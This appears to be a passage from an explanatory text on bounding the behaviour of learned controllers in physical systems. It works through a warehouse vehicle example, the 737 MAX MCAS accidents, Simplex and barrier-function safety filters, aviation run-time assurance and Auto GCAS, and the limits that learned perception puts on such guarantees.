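A moving vehicle's energy depends on the square of its speed. For the 300 kg warehouse vehicle:

impact energy = ½ × mass × speed²
at 2 m/s: ½ × 300 × 2² = 600 joules
at 0.3 m/s: ½ × 300 × 0.3² = 13.5 joules

A 20 kg sack of cement lands with about 600 joules of kinetic energy after falling 3 metres, and about 13.5 joules after falling 7 centimetres. Cutting the vehicle's speed to 15 percent of the original cuts its kinetic energy to about 2 percent.

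A person in an open aisle would not absorb all of that energy, because the vehicle would push them along. If the person has a mass of 75 kg and the two move off together, the energy that goes into squashing the bumper and the person's body is:

absorbed energy = ½ × (300 × 75) ÷ (300 + 75) × speed²
at 2 m/s: ½ × 60 × 2² = 120 joules
at 0.3 m/s: ½ × 60 × 0.3² = 2.7 joules

The person could still fall over and get hurt, but at 0.3 m/s the blow itself is small.

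The impact is worse if the person has their back to a wall, because they cannot move away and the bumper and their body have to absorb the full 13.5 joules. If the bumper and body compress by a total of 3 centimetres, the average force is 13.5 ÷ 0.03 = 450 newtons. A thick foam bumper that increases this distance to 10 centimetres would reduce the average force to 135 newtons.

The foam does nothing about the motor, which may keep pushing after the impact. Suppose the vehicle has to climb the ramp that rises 1 metre in every 10. Its motor then needs to provide at least this much force:

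force = mass × gravity × slope
= 300 × 9.8 × 0.1 ≈ 290 newtons

The same motor can press a trapped person against the wall with 290 newtons, roughly the weight of a 30 kg load on the chest. A speed clamp does not prevent this, because a motor drive set to hold 0.3 m/s will push harder when something slows the wheels.

Crushing can therefore remain a hazard at a speed that makes impacts mild. The vehicle can also still move with less clear floor ahead than it needs to stop, which was the hazard in the earlier analysis. Its stopping distance at 0.3 m/s is only about 17 centimetres, but it can get closer than that to a person by a wall. To remove the crushing hazard, designers would have to either limit the force as well, by fitting a weaker motor and giving up the ramp, or use the barrier that keeps the vehicle away from the wall.

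The lower speed is also expensive. Suppose each delivery is a round trip of 120 metres, with 60 seconds for loading and unloading. Ignoring the time needed to speed up and slow down, the vehicle could manage the following:

| Top speed | Impact energy | Stopping distance | Trips per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 m/s | 600 J | 2 m | 30 |
| 1 m/s | 150 J | 0.75 m | 20 |
| 0.5 m/s | 37.5 J | 0.31 m | 12 |
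| 0.3 m/s | 13.5 J | 0.17 m | 8 |

Halving the speed from 2 to 1 m/s is the best trade-off, because it removes three quarters of the vehicle's kinetic energy but only a third of the trips. At 0.3 m/s, the warehouse would need about four vehicles to do the work of one, and people would meet vehicles in the aisles more often. A company might reasonably prefer 1 m/s, but the vehicle would still have 150 joules of energy, which can injure somebody, so the company would have to rely on the vehicle detecting people.

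### Robots that work beside people

Factories face a similar choice when they put robot arms next to workers. ISO's current standard for industrial robots is *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025), or ISO 10218. Its first part is for robot makers and its second is for companies that install robots. According to the machine-safety firm IBF Solutions, the second part now includes ISO/TS 15066, a separate document on robots that work with people.

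IBF Solutions lists three ways for people and robots to work together. In hand-guided control, a worker leads the robot by hand. In speed and separation monitoring, the robot's permitted speed depends on how far away people are. Power and force limiting comes closest to a fixed limit. Robots that use it usually have no safety fence and may touch people.

SICK's *More safety for humans and machines*, an interview published by the sensor manufacturer, explains that the standard uses the human body's biomechanical limits to set how much force and pressure a collision may involve. Both limits are necessary because the same force can produce very different pressures. A robot that pushes with 100 newtons through a pad of 20 square centimetres exerts 5 newtons per square centimetre. The same force through a metal corner of 0.1 square centimetres produces 200 times the pressure.

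Limiting an arm's force works in principle even when its controller is learned, because the limit does not depend on how the controller chooses movements. But if the controller can choose what the arm picks up, it can change the shape of what touches the worker. An arm that is harmless holding a sponge could cut someone with the same force if it were holding a knife. Designers would have to restrict the objects within reach as well as the force.

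The standard also combines speed limits with other safety measures. iTeh's *Robotics — Safety requirements*, in its summary of the second part, lists speed limits alongside preventing trapping, limiting motion and checking that a stopped robot stays stopped.

### Small steps that add up

Limiting each action does not limit the total effect of many actions. MCAS, a function on the Boeing 737 MAX, is a well-documented example. It was conventional software, but the same problem can occur with a learned component.

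MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the aircraft's nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high relative to the oncoming air. A single MCAS command could move the stabiliser by at most 2.5 degrees, according to the Indonesian accident report quoted in Bellamy (2019). But the FAA (2020), the US aviation regulator, found that each command moved the stabiliser by a fixed amount regardless of its current position. Pilots could move it back with switches on the control wheel. If they did, and the sensor still gave a high reading, MCAS would issue another command 5 seconds later.

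Suppose that each command moves the stabiliser 2.5 degrees and the pilots undo only 2 degrees of it each time:

movement left after 10 commands = 10 × (2.5 − 2) = 5 degrees

Every command has stayed within its limit, but the stabiliser is now twice as far out of position as a single command could move it.

Something like this happened on Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) reports that one of the aircraft's two sensors read about 20 degrees higher than the other. In the last 6 minutes or so, the aircraft received more than 20 automatic nose-down commands. The crew countered them until the last few, which they did not fully reverse. All 189 people on board died. In March 2019, another 157 people died on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, where a sensor also gave false readings. SKYbrary's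 *B38M, en-route south east of Addis Ababa Ethiopia, 2019* lists four MCAS activations on that flight, which the crew eventually could not overcome.

Boeing had assessed the effects of a mistaken MCAS activation, but not this sequence. The Indonesian report, as quoted in Anchorage Daily News' *Indonesia's devastating final report blames Boeing 737 MAX design* (2019), found that Boeing had considered only 3 seconds of MCAS movement, up to 0.81 degrees, and no repeated activations. At that rate, a full 2.5 degrees would take about 9 seconds, which fits the flight recordings. The first automatic movements lasted 10 seconds on the Lion Air flight and 9 on the Ethiopian one.

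Accounts differ on whether Boeing tested a single full command. Boeing told the NTSB that pilots had tried one in a simulator, but according to the Indonesian findings reproduced by AirInsight, the tests never included the full 2.5 degrees. Even a test of one full command would have missed the main problem. Boeing had assumed that pilots could hold the aircraft level with the elevators, the hinged surfaces they move with the control column, but the Indonesian investigators found that the stabiliser's accumulated movement could become too large for the elevators to counter.

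The original limit on MCAS applied to the size of each stabiliser movement, and Boeing's redesign also takes account of the stabiliser's final position. According to the FAA, MCAS now compares both sensors and can activate only once each time they detect a high angle of attack. It also stops moving the stabiliser while the pilots can still control the aircraft with the elevator.

The warehouse vehicle could have the same flaw. Suppose it lines itself up with a loading bench by inching forward, and a clamp limits each command to 10 centimetres. One command might be harmless, but five would move the vehicle half a metre, which could be enough to pin a worker against the bench. Designers could fix this by limiting the total distance, which resets only when the worker presses a button.

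### Harm from doing too little

Limits are also less useful when the danger is that the component will do nothing, as automated insulin delivery shows. People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood sugar. In an automated system, a sensor under the skin measures their sugar level, and an algorithm, which may include a learned component, adjusts the dose from a pump. Too much insulin can make blood sugar fall so low that the person loses consciousness or dies, while too little lets it rise. Going without insulin for long enough can cause a life-threatening build-up of acids in the blood.

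A maximum dose guards against too much insulin, provided that it accounts for recent doses. Insulin keeps working for several hours, so doses can add up, much as the MCAS commands did. But if the algorithm wrongly gives no insulin all night, the patient becomes ill even though the dose never exceeds the maximum.

A minimum dose would not solve the problem, because the right amount changes. Suppose a patient with low blood sugar after exercise should have no insulin for the next hour, while the same patient, ill and with high blood sugar, needs at least 2 units an hour. No fixed range is safe in both situations, because its maximum would have to be 0 and its minimum 2. Designers can let the range change with the sugar reading, which makes safety depend on the sensor, or have the pump return to a preset dose when the algorithm stops responding, which makes safety depend on the pump detecting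 that failure.

Standing still is a safe state for the warehouse vehicle, so designers can use spring-applied brakes, which need power to release. If the speed controller produces no output and the brakes lose power, the vehicle stops. An insulin pump has no equivalent safe state, because stopping it for long is dangerous.

Spring-loaded brakes do not help when the camera system misses a person and the speed controller keeps commanding 2 m/s, which is the withheld brake command from the hazard analysis. A fixed limit would make this failure harmless only if the vehicle were so slow, and its motor so weak, that it could hit anyone anywhere in the warehouse without injuring them.

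### When people raise the limit

A limit that passes the test today may be raised later. The MCAS limit went from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees, according to *MAX's Return Delayed by FAA Reevaluation of 737 Safety Procedures*, a forum thread that copies a Seattle Times article on the Indonesian report. That increase made each command about four times as large.

The NTSB records that in March 2016 Boeing decided to revise MCAS to improve how the aircraft behaved close to a stall at low speeds. Pilots evaluated the revised function in a simulator, and Boeing left the function's hazard classification unchanged. A change made for a good safety reason can therefore still undermine an earlier safety argument.

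The people who might have objected did not have all the facts. The House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report* on the aircraft quotes an international review that found FAA technical staff would not have learned the limits on what MCAS could do from the certification documents. The committee also criticises Boeing for not telling the FAA about a test pilot who took more than 10 seconds to respond to a mistaken activation in a simulator and found the result "catastrophic". The Los Angeles Times' *Boeing failed to fully disclose key changes to 737 Max, report finds* (2020) reports that MCAS did not receive a detailed review early on because Boeing had indicated that it would not activate often.

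Commercial pressure could lead a manager to raise the warehouse vehicle's speed limit, because a vehicle that makes 8 trips an hour at 0.3 m/s could make 20 at 1 m/s. The higher speed would multiply the impact energy by about 11. If the limit is a number in a settings menu, the manager can change it in a minute, whereas replacing a low gear would require a mechanic and new parts. Physical limits are stronger partly because they are harder to relax without anyone noticing.

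Raising a limit could be safe if, for example, the warehouse has fenced people out of the aisle since the designers chose 0.3 m/s. But somebody has to repeat the test with the new limit and the new surroundings. Adding a ramp also requires a new test, even if the software hasn't changed. Retraining the speed controller does not by itself require one, as long as the limit is separate from the controller, because the test already assumed the worst outputs the controller could give.

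## How do safety filters and backup controllers work?

A fixed limit has to be strict enough for the worst case, even if that case is rare. Limiting the warehouse vehicle to 0.3 m/s keeps a collision mild for someone standing by a wall, but it also slows the vehicle in long empty aisles where it could safely travel at 2 m/s. Designers can avoid this unnecessary slowdown by making the limit depend on the current state, so that the vehicle may go fast when it has plenty of clear floor and must slow down otherwise.

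The **safe set** contains the states from which the system can still avoid the hazard. At 2 m/s, the vehicle travels 1.0 metre while reacting and 1.0 metre while braking, so it must start to stop by the time a person is 2.0 metres away. If it has not started by 1.9 metres, it can no longer stop in time, even though nobody has been hurt yet. A check that waits for visible danger therefore comes too late.

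A **safety filter** is a run-time check that passes, changes or replaces a learned component's output to keep the system in the safe set. It uses only that output and the machine's state, so, as with a fixed limit, engineers don't have to list the network's internal failures.

### The Simplex architecture

The Simplex architecture is a well-known type of safety filter with three parts. A learned controller normally runs the system. A **backup controller**, which is simpler and better verified, takes over when the filter rejects an output. A decision module chooses between them. In *On Using Real-Time Reachability for the Safety Assurance of Machine Learning Controllers*, Musau, Hamilton and colleagues compare the arrangement to a driving instructor's car with two steering wheels and two sets of brakes, where the student drives as long as the instructor can still step in.

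On the warehouse vehicle, the backup controller could simply apply the brakes. Ten times a second, the parts would do the following:

1. The learned speed controller outputs a command, such as "hold 2 m/s".
2. The decision module reads the vehicle's speed and the distance to the nearest person ahead.
3. It calculates where the vehicle will be at the next check if it follows the command, and whether the backup controller could still stop it from there.
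4. If the answer is yes, the command goes through. If not, the backup controller brakes.

The vehicle moves 0.2 metres between checks. If a person is 2.3 metres away, the gap would be 2.1 metres at the next check, so the filter allows the command. If the person is 2.1 metres away, the gap would be 1.9 metres at the next check, which is too close, so the backup controller has to brake now. Checking only ten times a second therefore reduces the usable floor by up to 0.2 metres.

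Before anyone uses the vehicle, its designers have to prove that the backup controller works from every state in which it might take over, and that the decision module always hands over early enough. They don't have to prove anything about the learned controller. The proof is easy for a vehicle that only has to brake in a straight line, but much harder for an aircraft. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues explain in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (2021) that engineers can calculate a backup controller and a switching rule directly if the system's equations and limits are linear, but have no direct method otherwise.

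Designers also need a rule for returning control to the learned controller. If it resumed as soon as its command looked acceptable, the vehicle might switch between controllers several times a second. Musau and colleagues' Simplex system for a one-tenth-scale racing car returned control only after 25 acceptable commands in a row, which took 1.25 seconds.

### Checking the backup while the system runs

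Mehmood and colleagues remove the need to verify the backup controller in advance. In their black-box version of Simplex, either controller can be a neural network, and either can be wrong. The decision module checks one plan at a time and always keeps an approved plan in reserve.

Suppose the warehouse vehicle has 2.3 metres of clear floor and the learned controller's command is to hold 2 m/s for the next 0.1 s. The backup controller builds a plan that starts with this command and continues with "brake to a stop and stay there". The decision module tests the plan on a model of the vehicle:

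floor needed = 0.2 + 2.0 = 2.2 metres

The plan fits, so the decision module stores it and the vehicle carries out its first command. That leaves 2.1 metres of clear floor. The next plan also needs 2.2 metres, so the decision module rejects it and continues with the stored plan, whose next command is to brake. The vehicle stops with 0.1 metres to spare.

An approved plan has to be permanently safe, meaning the system would stay safe if it repeated the plan's last command forever. For a vehicle on a warehouse floor, a last command to stay in place passes this test. For a group of aircraft, which cannot stop, Mehmood and colleagues suggest flying in non-crossing circles until a person can intervene.

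They prove that the system stays safe whatever the two controllers output, provided that it starts with a permanently safe plan and the decision module approves only permanently safe plans. At each step, the decision module either replaces the stored plan with another safe one or continues with the old plan, the rest of which is still safe, so the system always has a safe plan stored. If a check takes too long, the decision module can abandon it and follow the stored plan.

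A decision module that rejected every new plan would also satisfy this theorem, but the vehicle would never go anywhere. Mehmood and colleagues therefore prove a second theorem, which shows that the learned controller keeps full control if its commands always leave a way to recover, the backup controller always finds a safe plan where one exists, and the decision module approves every safe plan. Real components will not always meet these conditions, but each failure to meet them causes unnecessary interventions rather than accidents.

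One of their case studies simulates F-16 fighter aircraft that use neural networks to avoid one another. When the networks controlled the aircraft directly, two collided. With the filter, 15 aircraft crossed a circle while staying at least 1,500 feet apart. They moved in a pattern resembling a roundabout, which nobody had designed.

### Control barrier functions

The Simplex decision module either leaves a command unchanged or switches entirely to the backup controller. A filter based on a control barrier function can make smaller, earlier corrections.

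Designers first choose a function h of the system's state that is positive inside the safe set, zero at its edge and negative outside. For the warehouse vehicle, h can be the floor left over after an emergency stop that starts now. At 2 m/s, with a person standing 3 metres away, h is 3 − 2 = 1 metre. The filter then permits only commands that satisfy the control barrier condition:

dh/dt ≥ −α(h)

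The left side, dh/dt, is the rate at which h would change under the command. On the right side, α (alpha) is a function the designers choose that is zero when h is zero and increases with h. The condition lets the vehicle use up spare floor quickly when it has a lot and only slowly when it has little. When h reaches zero, the right side is also zero, so h cannot fall further and the vehicle stays in the safe set.

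For a simple example, let α(h) = k × h, with k equal to 1 per second. Let v be the vehicle's speed and a its acceleration when the command takes effect, with a negative for braking. The hardest braking available is 2 m/s², so:

dh/dt = −v × (1 + a ÷ 2)

At a steady speed, a is zero and the vehicle uses up its spare floor at speed v. Under full braking, a is −2 and h stays constant, because the distance to the person and the distance needed for braking shrink together. At 2 m/s, the condition becomes:

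−2 × (1 + a ÷ 2) ≥ −h
a ≤ h − 2

Among the permitted commands, the filter chooses the one nearest to the learned controller's:

filtered command = the permitted u with the smallest |u − u_L|

Here u is a possible command and u_L is the command from the learned controller. If the person is 3 metres away, the filter permits only slowing at 1 m/s² or more. It changes a command to hold speed into a command to slow at 1 m/s², and leaves a command to slow at 1.5 m/s² unchanged.

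The table compares this filter with a Simplex switch that checks continuously. In each row, the vehicle is moving at 2 m/s when the person comes into view, and the learned controller commands it to hold that speed.

| Distance to person | Spare floor, h | Barrier filter | Simplex switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0 m | 2.0 m | No change | No change |
| 3.5 m | 1.5 m | Slow at 0.5 m/s² | No change |
| 3.0 m | 1.0 m | Slow at 1.0 m/s² | No change |
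| 2.5 m | 0.5 m | Slow at 1.5 m/s² | No change |
| 2.0 m | 0 | Slow at 2.0 m/s² | Slow at 2.0 m/s² |

If the person is standing still and comes into view at least 4 metres away, the barrier filter never has to brake harder than about 1 m/s². The tall stack of boxes in the hazard analysis tips at about 1.6 m/s², so it would stay upright. The Simplex switch would tip it over every time. The drawback of the filter is that the vehicle starts slowing for people 4 metres away. Raising k to 4 would delay this until they were 2.5 metres away, but make the braking harsher.

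Rowanhill and colleagues study this kind of filter for aircraft controlled by neural networks.

*Bridging the Gap* (2023) points out that a filter with several constraints also needs a mathematical analysis showing that it can satisfy all of them together. Suppose the warehouse vehicle's designers add a second constraint that it must never brake harder than 1.6 m/s², to protect the load. If a person steps out 2 metres ahead, the vehicle must brake at 2 m/s² to meet the first constraint, which would violate the second, so the filter has no permitted command to choose. The designers could rank protecting people above protecting the load, or they could remove the conflict by using the low roof that stops workers from building tall stacks.

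**Shielding** does a similar job for systems with a finite list of states and actions. Before the system runs, a computer marks every state in which harm occurs. It then marks every state where each available action could lead to a marked one, and repeats this step until it finds no more states to mark. While the system runs, the shield blocks any action that could lead to a marked state.

For example, suppose an aisle is divided into equal cells and the vehicle can change its speed by at most one cell per step. It is moving at two cells per step, with two free cells between it and a person. If it held that speed for one more step, it would not hit anyone, but it would have no free cells left and could not slow below one cell per step. The shield therefore blocks the action and makes the vehicle slow down now. The drawback is the size of the calculation, since adding a second person who could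 be in any of 100 cells multiplies the number of states by 100.

### What the guarantee assumes

These guarantees hold for any output from the learned controller, but only if the model of the machine's motion is correct, the calculations finish in time, the measurements are accurate, and the system can reach a safe state.

A small error in the model can be enough to cause a collision. Suppose the floor is wet and the brakes slow the vehicle at 1.5 m/s² when the filter assumes 2 m/s². The filter starts the stop at 2.0 metres, and the vehicle covers the first metre while reacting:

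speed on reaching the person = √(2² − 2 × 1.5 × 1) = 1 m/s

The model also has to cover what people do. A person walking towards the vehicle at 1.5 m/s covers 2.25 metres in the 1.5 seconds the vehicle takes to stop, so the filter would have to act when they were 4.25 metres apart. Designers can allow for wet floors and approaching people, but the vehicle will then slow down more often when it doesn't need to. Rowanhill and colleagues list the evidence that would support such assumptions, including reviewed models of the vehicle, stated limits on outside disturbances, known delays, and simulations of unusual cases.

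Late calculations have a similar effect. If the command to stop comes 0.1 s late, the vehicle travels another 0.2 metres at full speed and reaches the person at about 0.9 m/s. The racing car built by Musau and colleagues ran its check 20 times a second. Each check covered the next second and usually had 25 milliseconds to finish. In the hardware tests, the car missed fewer than 2 percent of its deadlines on average. That is a good result for an ordinary operating system, but a proof that assumes every calculation finishes on time does not cover the missed deadlines.

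Newer robot controllers make timing harder because they often produce actions in batches. Gao and colleagues describe π0, which predicts 50 actions at a time and carries out 16 of them, at 20 per second, before planning again. That takes 0.8 s, during which the warehouse vehicle could travel 1.6 metres. A filter that checked the batch only at the start could miss a person who stepped out just afterwards. It would have to check each action against new measurements just before the action was carried out.

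Some recent systems add a fast learned component that corrects the actions of a slower one. Gao and colleagues report an experiment in which robots using such a component and further training succeeded in 116 of 120 attempts at moving tasks, up from 50. This large improvement in performance is not evidence of a safety guarantee, because the correcting component is itself learned and the experiment measured how often robots completed their tasks. The survey treats rejecting outdated or impermissible actions as a separate job.

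Accurate measurements matter just as much. If the camera system misses a person, the filter calculates a large h and lets the vehicle continue at full speed. The proofs above do not address this weakness in filters that rely on learned perception.

The last assumption is that the backup controller can bring the system to a safe state. Musau and colleagues used a backup controller that steered towards gaps between obstacles, and they had not formally verified it. The car collided in 93 of their 1,440 simulations. The learned controllers had been trained on a track without traffic cones, and some of the simulations added cones in random positions. Of the collisions, 53 happened at the highest speed with controllers trained to imitate another driver, and the researchers eliminated these 53 in later runs by looking further ahead. They acknowledge that the car could still enter a state from which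 every path leads to a collision.

The real car had no collisions in 80 runs, but this is mainly evidence that the backup controller could drive around an empty track. The laboratory track was too small for obstacles and so narrow that the filter frequently predicted a collision with the walls. On average, the learned controllers controlled the car for only about 9 to 26 percent of the time, depending on the controller and settings.

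### When the fallback causes the harm

A robotaxi accident in San Francisco shows how a normally sensible fallback can injure somebody. On 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise. The Cruise car braked but hit her too, and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her trapped underneath, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres).

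According to the recall notice Cruise filed the following month, the car's software had wrongly classified the crash as a side impact, so it commanded the car to pull out of traffic when it should have stayed where it was. The recall covered 950 cars.

Pulling over after a minor collision usually makes sense, because a car stopped in a traffic lane can cause another crash. Mehmood and colleagues give steering to the roadside and stopping as an example of a safe plan for an autonomous car. The plan is safe only if the model includes everything that matters, and in this case it did not include a person under the car. A decision module could have found the route clear of traffic and approved the manoeuvre.

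The warehouse vehicle's safe state could fail in the same way. Standing still with the brakes on is normally harmless, but not if the vehicle has pinned somebody against a wall. The spring-applied brakes would hold it in place, and cutting the power would not release them. Designers would need to provide a way to free the person, such as a lever that releases the brakes so that workers can push the vehicle back. They would also have to prevent anyone from using the lever on the ramp, where the vehicle could roll away.

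### Safety filters on aircraft

Filters are of particular interest in aviation because the usual methods for approving aviation software do not suit learned components. The U.S. Air Force's *Using AI/Complex Functions to Support Safety Critical Functionality* (2022) warns that such components typically do not meet all the requirements for verifying software, and that aircraft programmes may need special architectures to use them.

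ASTM F3269, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), describes one such architecture for drones. A safety monitor watches the learned component or the aircraft's behaviour, and a switch can replace the component's output with that of a "recovery function", ASTM's term for a backup controller. An input manager checks data before the other parts use it. For example, it would mark a compass reading of 400 degrees as invalid.

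The standard requires designers to identify the conditions in which a recovery function can keep the aircraft safe, then those in which the monitor can detect trouble. The system is protected only where the two overlap. If the warehouse vehicle's monitor works in every lit aisle, but the brakes can stop it in time only on level floors, the protection covers lit, level aisles, and the company must not use the vehicle in a dark aisle or on the ramp.

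In one of ASTM's four scenarios, the protection fails because the recovery function takes over but cannot keep the aircraft within its limits. The standard therefore requires designers to measure every delay from the sensor to the end of the recovery, and to detect and handle failures in the protective parts. It also advises them to keep the false alarm rate acceptable and not to use the architecture to make up for a poorly designed component.

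### Keeping a taxiing aircraft on the runway

*Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) describes a demonstration based on an earlier edition of the ASTM standard. A neural network used camera images to estimate how far an aircraft was from the centre line as it taxied, and the estimate guided the steering. The main requirement was to keep the aircraft on the runway or taxiway without stopping unnecessarily. Collins Aerospace, where Cofer works, built the system with three partners on a Boeing autonomy platform, for a programme run by the US defence research agency DARPA.

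Three monitors estimated the aircraft's position without using the neural network. One used GPS. Another used conventional edge and pattern detection to find the centre line in images, and corrected the GPS estimate. The third tracked the aircraft's accelerations and took over if neither of the others was available. A selector chose the estimate with the highest confidence, and a contingency manager used that estimate to command the aircraft to continue at normal speed, slow down or halt. Slowing down shortened the stopping distance and gave the network time to improve its estimate, which avoided some stops. A separate monitor compared the network's input with its training data to help determine when the aircraft could return to normal speed.

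The team deliberately trained the network badly, using only images taken in the morning, and then ran it at four in the afternoon. In another test, they trained it on afternoon images and ran it at noon. The monitors intervened both times to keep the aircraft safe.

This clearly shows that a filter can handle a bad network, but the team chose the defect, and Cofer gives no failure rate over many runs. Cofer also asks whether engineers can always build monitors that are simpler to verify than the learned component. They could for taxiing, because GPS gives another measurement of the aircraft's position. The warehouse vehicle has no equivalent way to locate people, because they do not usually carry GPS receivers.

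### Ground collision avoidance on the F-16

The F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, has protected pilots since 2014. ASTM uses this type of system as an example of its architecture, with the pilot in the role of the learned component. Even licensed pilots can become disoriented or lose consciousness, and nobody can list in advance every way they might fail.

The system compares the aircraft's predicted path with a digital map of the terrain. If a crash is imminent, it rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g, five times the force of gravity. It waits until the last moment so that it doesn't interfere with pilots who are flying low on purpose. Pilots can override it, and it returns control once the aircraft is heading clear of the ground.

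The last moment depends on how much height the recovery needs, much as the warehouse vehicle's depends on its stopping distance. Suppose an aircraft is diving at 30 degrees at 200 m/s. Roughly 4 g of the pull is left to bend its path upwards after supporting its weight:

radius of the pull-up = speed² ÷ (4 × 9.8) = 200² ÷ 39.2 ≈ 1,020 metres
height lost = radius × (1 − cos 30°) ≈ 140 metres

If the aircraft also needs a second to roll upright, it loses another 100 metres first. A 100-metre map error could reduce the margin by the same amount. The US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) confirms that Auto GCAS relies on both GPS and a terrain database.

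Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the system with saving 13 pilots and 12 aircraft, and says it runs on more than 600 F-16s. One of the pilots was a student who lost consciousness during a high-speed manoeuvre and regained it as the aircraft was recovering. AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives slightly lower counts of 12 pilots and 11 aircraft. It also attributes 75 percent of F-16 deaths to flying a working aircraft into the ground, and claims that the system can prevent 98 percent of these.

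The rescues are strong evidence that a filter can save lives outside a laboratory, although both counts come from organisations that helped to develop the system, and neither organisation reports how many recoveries failed or were unnecessary. The evidence applies only partly to learned controllers. Pilots fly safely nearly all the time, so Auto GCAS rarely has to act. It also protects against hitting the ground, which is mapped and doesn't move. The warehouse vehicle's filter would have to protect people who are moving, and act every time the learned controller went too fast near one of them.

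### Is a safety filter inherently safe design?

A safety filter, like a clamp, controls the hazard without removing it. The warehouse vehicle can still travel at 2 m/s towards someone 1 metre away if the filter crashes, a technician switches it off or its wheel sensor sticks. Strictly, the filter is therefore a protective device and belongs under safeguarding in ISO 12100's order of measures.

The filter does share one advantage with a low gear: its guarantee covers every output the learned controller could give. The system can tolerate any number of controller failures, including kinds nobody imagined, and the vehicle will still stop in time as long as the filter works and its assumptions hold. But if the filter has no backup, the system cannot tolerate a wrong command while the filter is broken.

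A broken filter is also easy to miss. If the learned controller behaves well for a month, the vehicle will drive normally whether or not the filter works, and the first sign of a fault could be an injury. Workers can test the filter each morning by placing a dummy in the aisle and sending a command to drive towards it at 2 m/s. If the vehicle does not stop, they should take it out of service.

Designers can also combine the filter with a fixed limit, such as a top speed of 1 m/s, so that any collision is less severe if the filter fails.

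## What if the safe limit depends on learned perception?

A safety filter can stop the warehouse vehicle in time whatever its speed controller commands, as long as the measured distance to the nearest person is right. The vehicle gets that distance from its camera system, which is itself a learned component. Limiting the camera system's outputs as well is much harder.

If a person is standing 2 metres ahead, "hold 2 m/s" is a dangerous command, and a filter can block it. The camera system's output "the aisle is clear" is correct for most of the day but dangerous when somebody is in the aisle, and the output alone cannot show whether somebody is there. Designers cannot forbid this output altogether, because the vehicle would then never move.

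Designers can make the filter rely less on learned perception. Suppose the filter is set to use at most 1 metre of clear floor, whatever the camera system reports. The vehicle could then travel at no more than about 1.2 m/s, the fastest speed at which it can stop within 1 metre. This amounts to an ordinary speed limit, and the vehicle would still hit a person the camera system missed.

Many filter designs do not address this problem. *Perception-Limited Smooth Safety Filtering* (2025) notes that classical filters based on control barrier functions implicitly assume full perception of the surroundings.

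### Errors that a margin can cover

Suppose first that the camera system detects everybody but can misjudge their distance by up to 0.5 metres in either direction. The vehicle needs 2 metres to stop from top speed, so:

margin needed = stopping distance + largest distance error
= 2 + 0.5 = 2.5 metres

The filter has to start braking when the reported distance falls to 2.5 metres. The person might be 2 metres away, and the vehicle would stop just in time, or 3 metres away, and it would stop a metre short of them. Without the extra half metre, the filter would not start braking until the reported distance fell to 2 metres. The person could then be only 1.5 metres away, and the vehicle would hit them at about 1.4 m/s.

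Now suppose the camera system misses the person altogether and reports the end wall, 20 metres away. The person is 2 metres ahead, so the distance error is 18 metres. A margin that covered this error would have to be 20 metres, the whole length of the aisle, so the vehicle could not use the aisle at top speed even when it was empty. A longer aisle would need a longer margin.

*Learning-Based Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions for Obstacle Avoidance under State Estimation Error* (Rober, Jia and How, 2026) measured what happens when a filter ignores errors of the first kind. The paper simulated a small drone flying past an obstacle, with 1,000 flights at each setting. With a standard barrier filter, the drone violated its safety limits in 0.1 percent of flights when the position error was small, and in 17.7 percent when the error was three times as large. The paper's own two filters,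 which account for the largest possible error, had no violations at either setting, and the faster one added only about 1 percent to the average flight time.

They also tested a four-legged robot that underestimated how far it had walked by up to 18 percent, and added a sideways error of 15 centimetres. The robot hit an obstacle in 3 of 10 trials with the standard filter and in none of 10 with the error-aware filter. These errors came from the robot's estimate of its own position rather than from learned vision, and the researchers gave the filter the maximum size of the errors. Nobody can give the warehouse vehicle's filter a similarly useful figure for a person the camera system does not detect.

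### How much protection does learned perception lose?

*Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (Agarwal, 2026) measured the effect of learned perception more directly. A learned policy controlled a simulated robot arm, and a barrier filter was meant to keep the arm away from an object it should not disturb. A vision-language model named the object, a learned detector located it in camera images, and a conventional tracking method followed it as it moved. Agarwal then replaced parts of this chain with exact information from the simulator. Each result below comes from 624 runs in which the object moved 30 centimetres, and a collision means the object shifted by more than about 1 millimetre from where it should have been.

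| Information available to the filter | Runs with a collision |
|---|---|
| No filter | 46.0% |
| Exact shape and true motion | 18.4% |
| Shape from the learned detector, true motion | 20.2% |
| Shape from the learned detector, tracked motion | 22.4% |
| Position measured once and then frozen | 30.3% |

With exact information, the filter reduced collisions by about 28 percentage points. It kept roughly 85 percent of that reduction with the detector and tracker together, and 57 percent with the frozen position. The frozen version also gave the detector a different text prompt, so the missing tracking may not explain the whole difference. The filter failed in 18.4 percent of runs even with exact information, so perception was not the only weakness. It only approximated how the arm would move, and when it could find no permitted command, it carried out the original one instead of switching to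 a backup controller.

In 6 of the 624 runs, the model named the wrong object, using the same plausible but incorrect phrase each time, so the filter protected the wrong thing. The overall collision rate was still 22.4 percent, the same as with the correct name, so an engineer who looked only at that rate would miss these errors.

*Your Model Already Knows* (2026), which tests another filter for robot arms, describes similar difficulties. Noisy measurements can make an obstacle seem larger or smaller than it is, and the tracker can confuse objects when something blocks the view. These errors cause either needless caution or a collision.

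### Unfamiliar objects and unsuitable conditions

The National Academies concluded in 2025 that learned components have significant error rates because sensors give an incomplete picture, as when a pallet hides a worker, and because learning is statistical, so a model tends to do better on common cases than on rare ones. A model can also rely on the wrong clue. One system that distinguished bears from dogs used snow in the background as evidence of a bear. Better training data can reduce these errors, but the committee expects learned perception will never be perfect and wants designers to plan for errors.

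One precaution is a novelty detector, which raises an alarm when an input is unlike the training data. The National Academies recommend one for each learned component, but warn that these detectors make mistakes too. A network learns the features it needs for its training task. If everyone in the training photographs was standing, the network may have learned nothing about posture, and the detector may not flag a crouching worker as unusual.

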